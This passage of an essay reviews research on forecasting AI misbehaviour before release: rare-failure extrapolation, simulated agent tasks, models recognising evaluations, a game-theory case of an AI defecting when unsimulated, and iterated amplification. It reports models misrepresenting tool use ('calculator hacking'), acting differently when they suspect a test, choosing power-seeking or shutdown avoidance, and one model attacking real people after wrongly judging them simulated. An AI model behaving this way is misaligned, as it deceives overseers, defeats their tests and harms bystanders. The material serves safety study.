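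Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this correlation is easy to achieve, because certain kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It helped most where the new model differed from the old one, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

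The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between their test set-up and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

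People outside the company can do something similar with public conversations. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. But outsiders still need access to the new model, and its developer can restrict that access or spoil the outputs.

A few samples of a new model can be enough to forecast its abilities. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's benchmark scores from a few of its other scores and the scores of older models. For eight models released in 2025, the typical error was between 6 and 12 points when the method used one of the new model's scores, and between 0.5 and 4 points when it used ten.

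All these successors were fairly close to their predecessors. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intended. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, a possibility that matters most for a much smarter successor.

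### Rare situations with high stakes

Sampling an existing system can also miss rare but catastrophic behaviour. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting such failures before any have occurred. The method measures the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer was harmless. The highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and the method assumes that −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n, where p is the highest probability expected among n queries. It fits this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extends it to larger n.

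Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) probability of producing a certain behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the straight-line assumption it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A behaviour that would almost certainly not appear in the original test could therefore realistically appear among 100,000 queries.

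Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader test of the riskiest single query, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error in this test was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, although most involved very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

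The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many sets of instructions. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

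The largest simulated deployment was about a thousand times the size of the test, but real deployments can involve billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If a system would behave badly only after some unprecedented event, the test queries may not produce even small probabilities of bad behavior to extrapolate from.

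### Long plans

Each label in Williams and colleagues' main study was a single reply. An AI agent on a larger task may take hundreds of actions, and each depends on what the earlier ones did to files, websites or people. A forecaster who wants labels for the whole task has to provide the results of those actions. Letting an unreleased system act in the real world to get them could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent.

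Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the result of each action. They used about 120,000 recorded coding tasks by OpenAI staff and tested whether a judge model could tell real task records from simulated ones. When the simulator had no aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could use the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past results of similar actions and read-only access to network services.

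The original record is less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A smarter system would probably do this more often, and the simulator would then have to predict the effects of actions that its designers might not understand. The simulator's errors would also compound over a long plan. A plan that takes a year in the real world, such as an attempt to win over a group of people, can't provide many real labels.

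### Tests that the system recognises

AlphaGo Zero's search chooses moves the same way whether a position comes from training or from a match, but an AI system might act differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

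A system that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), cheema examines Anthropic's own tests of the released model. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

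Without that information, a larger training set doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be tests and 5% of those it takes to be real. A forecaster trained on 10,000 recognised tests will estimate about 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. A million tests would cut the standard error to 0.01 points, but the estimate would still be about a fifth of the rate in situations the system takes to be real, because the labels, though accurate, only record its behaviour in recognised tests.

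The forecaster could use only the tests that the system did not recognise. If the system failed to recognise 4% of 10,000 tests, the forecaster would have 400 labels, and the standard error for a 5% rate would be about 1.1 percentage points. But those 400 situations may be unusual in other ways, and a system can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example that shows why it matters whether an AI can recognize a simulation. Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but if it defects, she loses everything. With no way to check, she refuses. Suppose instead that she can pay $7,000 to run a copy first, and the AI either can't tell that this is a simulation or can't react to it. In one equilibrium,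 the company has its AI defect only 7% of the time, and Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

If a defecting AI recognised every simulation and cooperated there, checking would tell Alice nothing. Even partial recognition can make it worthless. A check is most valuable to her when the chance of defection is 20%, because trusting the AI and refusing it then both have an expected value of zero. If the AI recognises a share q of simulations, checking yields an average of

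0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 × q − 7 = 13 − 20q

thousand dollars. So the check is never worth its price if the AI recognises more than 65% of simulations.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests will stay informative only if their designers allow for systems that understand their situation. One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own activity, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

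That remedy works best for situations that have already occurred in ordinary use. Testers have to invent the rare, high-stakes situations, and invented situations are more likely to look like tests.

A system can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated versions of the incident. As in the original, it often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system believes that it is in a simulation. A forecaster that discarded all labels from such cases would lose evidence that could have warned of the July incident.

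### Iterated amplification

Samples are useful only if someone can interpret them. Recording a Go move takes no judgement, but a label such as "deceived the user" depends on the judgement of a person or a model. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the system's written reasoning, which may be less readable in future systems. If a system is much smarter than its judges, they may mislabel its behaviour.

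Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems so that this gap never becomes large. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process with four parts that run at the same time.

1. A person answers questions by splitting each one into subquestions, giving these to copies of the current AI system, and combining the answers.
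2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
3. This second model, with help from copies of the current system, answers many more questions.
4. The AI system learns to predict those answers, and the improved system supplies the copies that help with later questions.

At first the system answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can do without help. Once it has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. If every question splits into three and the system learns each stage perfectly, then after ten more stages it would approximate a tree of people with 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, at the bottom level.

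In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compares this process to AlphaGo Zero's training. The main parts correspond as follows.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The policy network | The AI system answering alone |
| Stronger player | A search that uses the network | A person who uses several copies of the system |
| Source of the goal | The rules of Go | The person's choices in splitting questions and combining answers |

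The developer again builds the stronger player from its predictor and can sample both at every stage. The person overseeing the next system can also use copies of the latest one. That person stays close to the next system only with the copies' help, and without it may eventually be as far behind as an amateur is behind AlphaGo Zero.

Amplification works only if several copies of the system working together do better than one, so people must be able to split hard questions into easier ones. The training questions must also cover every subquestion that comes up. Christiano and colleagues tested the process on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers,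 whereas amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question.

These experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person. They therefore show that training can be stable when the stronger player keeps changing and there is no outside measure of success, but they do not show that people can break difficult real questions into parts.

### Objections to iterated amplification

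In the comments on Christiano's comparison, one reader calls the learning step the hardest part to make safe. The AI system learns to predict the answers of the person and the copies, but it may reach those answers in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues expect this and see it as an advantage, because working through every subquestion separately can be inefficient. Because of this difference, an overseer who understands how the training answers were produced may still not know what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. A reply suggests looking for the system's worst behaviour during training, verifying its properties mathematically and making its internal workings easier to inspect.

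Another objection is that amplification lacks the grounding that AlphaGo Zero gets from winning or losing games. One reader answers that the person must eventually answer some questions without the system's help, which also ties the process to reality. Someone replies that this is true of collecting training data but not of the simulated reasoning, which has no equivalent to winning a game. According to the same discussion, this weakness was part of the reason for the experiments on artificial problems.

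The combined system also doesn't necessarily share the good intentions of its parts. Someone who answers a small subquestion honestly may have no idea what the full answer is for. Christiano agrees that some ways of strengthening a system would change its aims, such as using a search like AlphaGo Zero's to pursue a simple goal in the real world. He hopes that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer would not do this, but the method assumes this without establishing it.

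The commenter who worried about the learning step also doubted that such a system could compete with less restricted ones. He gave a narrow version of the method a 5% chance of producing a human-level system within twice the time an unrestricted project would need, 30% within ten times and 60% within a hundred times. Christiano had been more optimistic, writing in 2017 that the basic strategy had perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually producing safe systems as capable as the best of their kind.

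If the commenter is right, the first AI system much smarter than people will probably come from a developer that did not use amplification. Other developers could then understand their own systems well but have no copies of that first one to sample.
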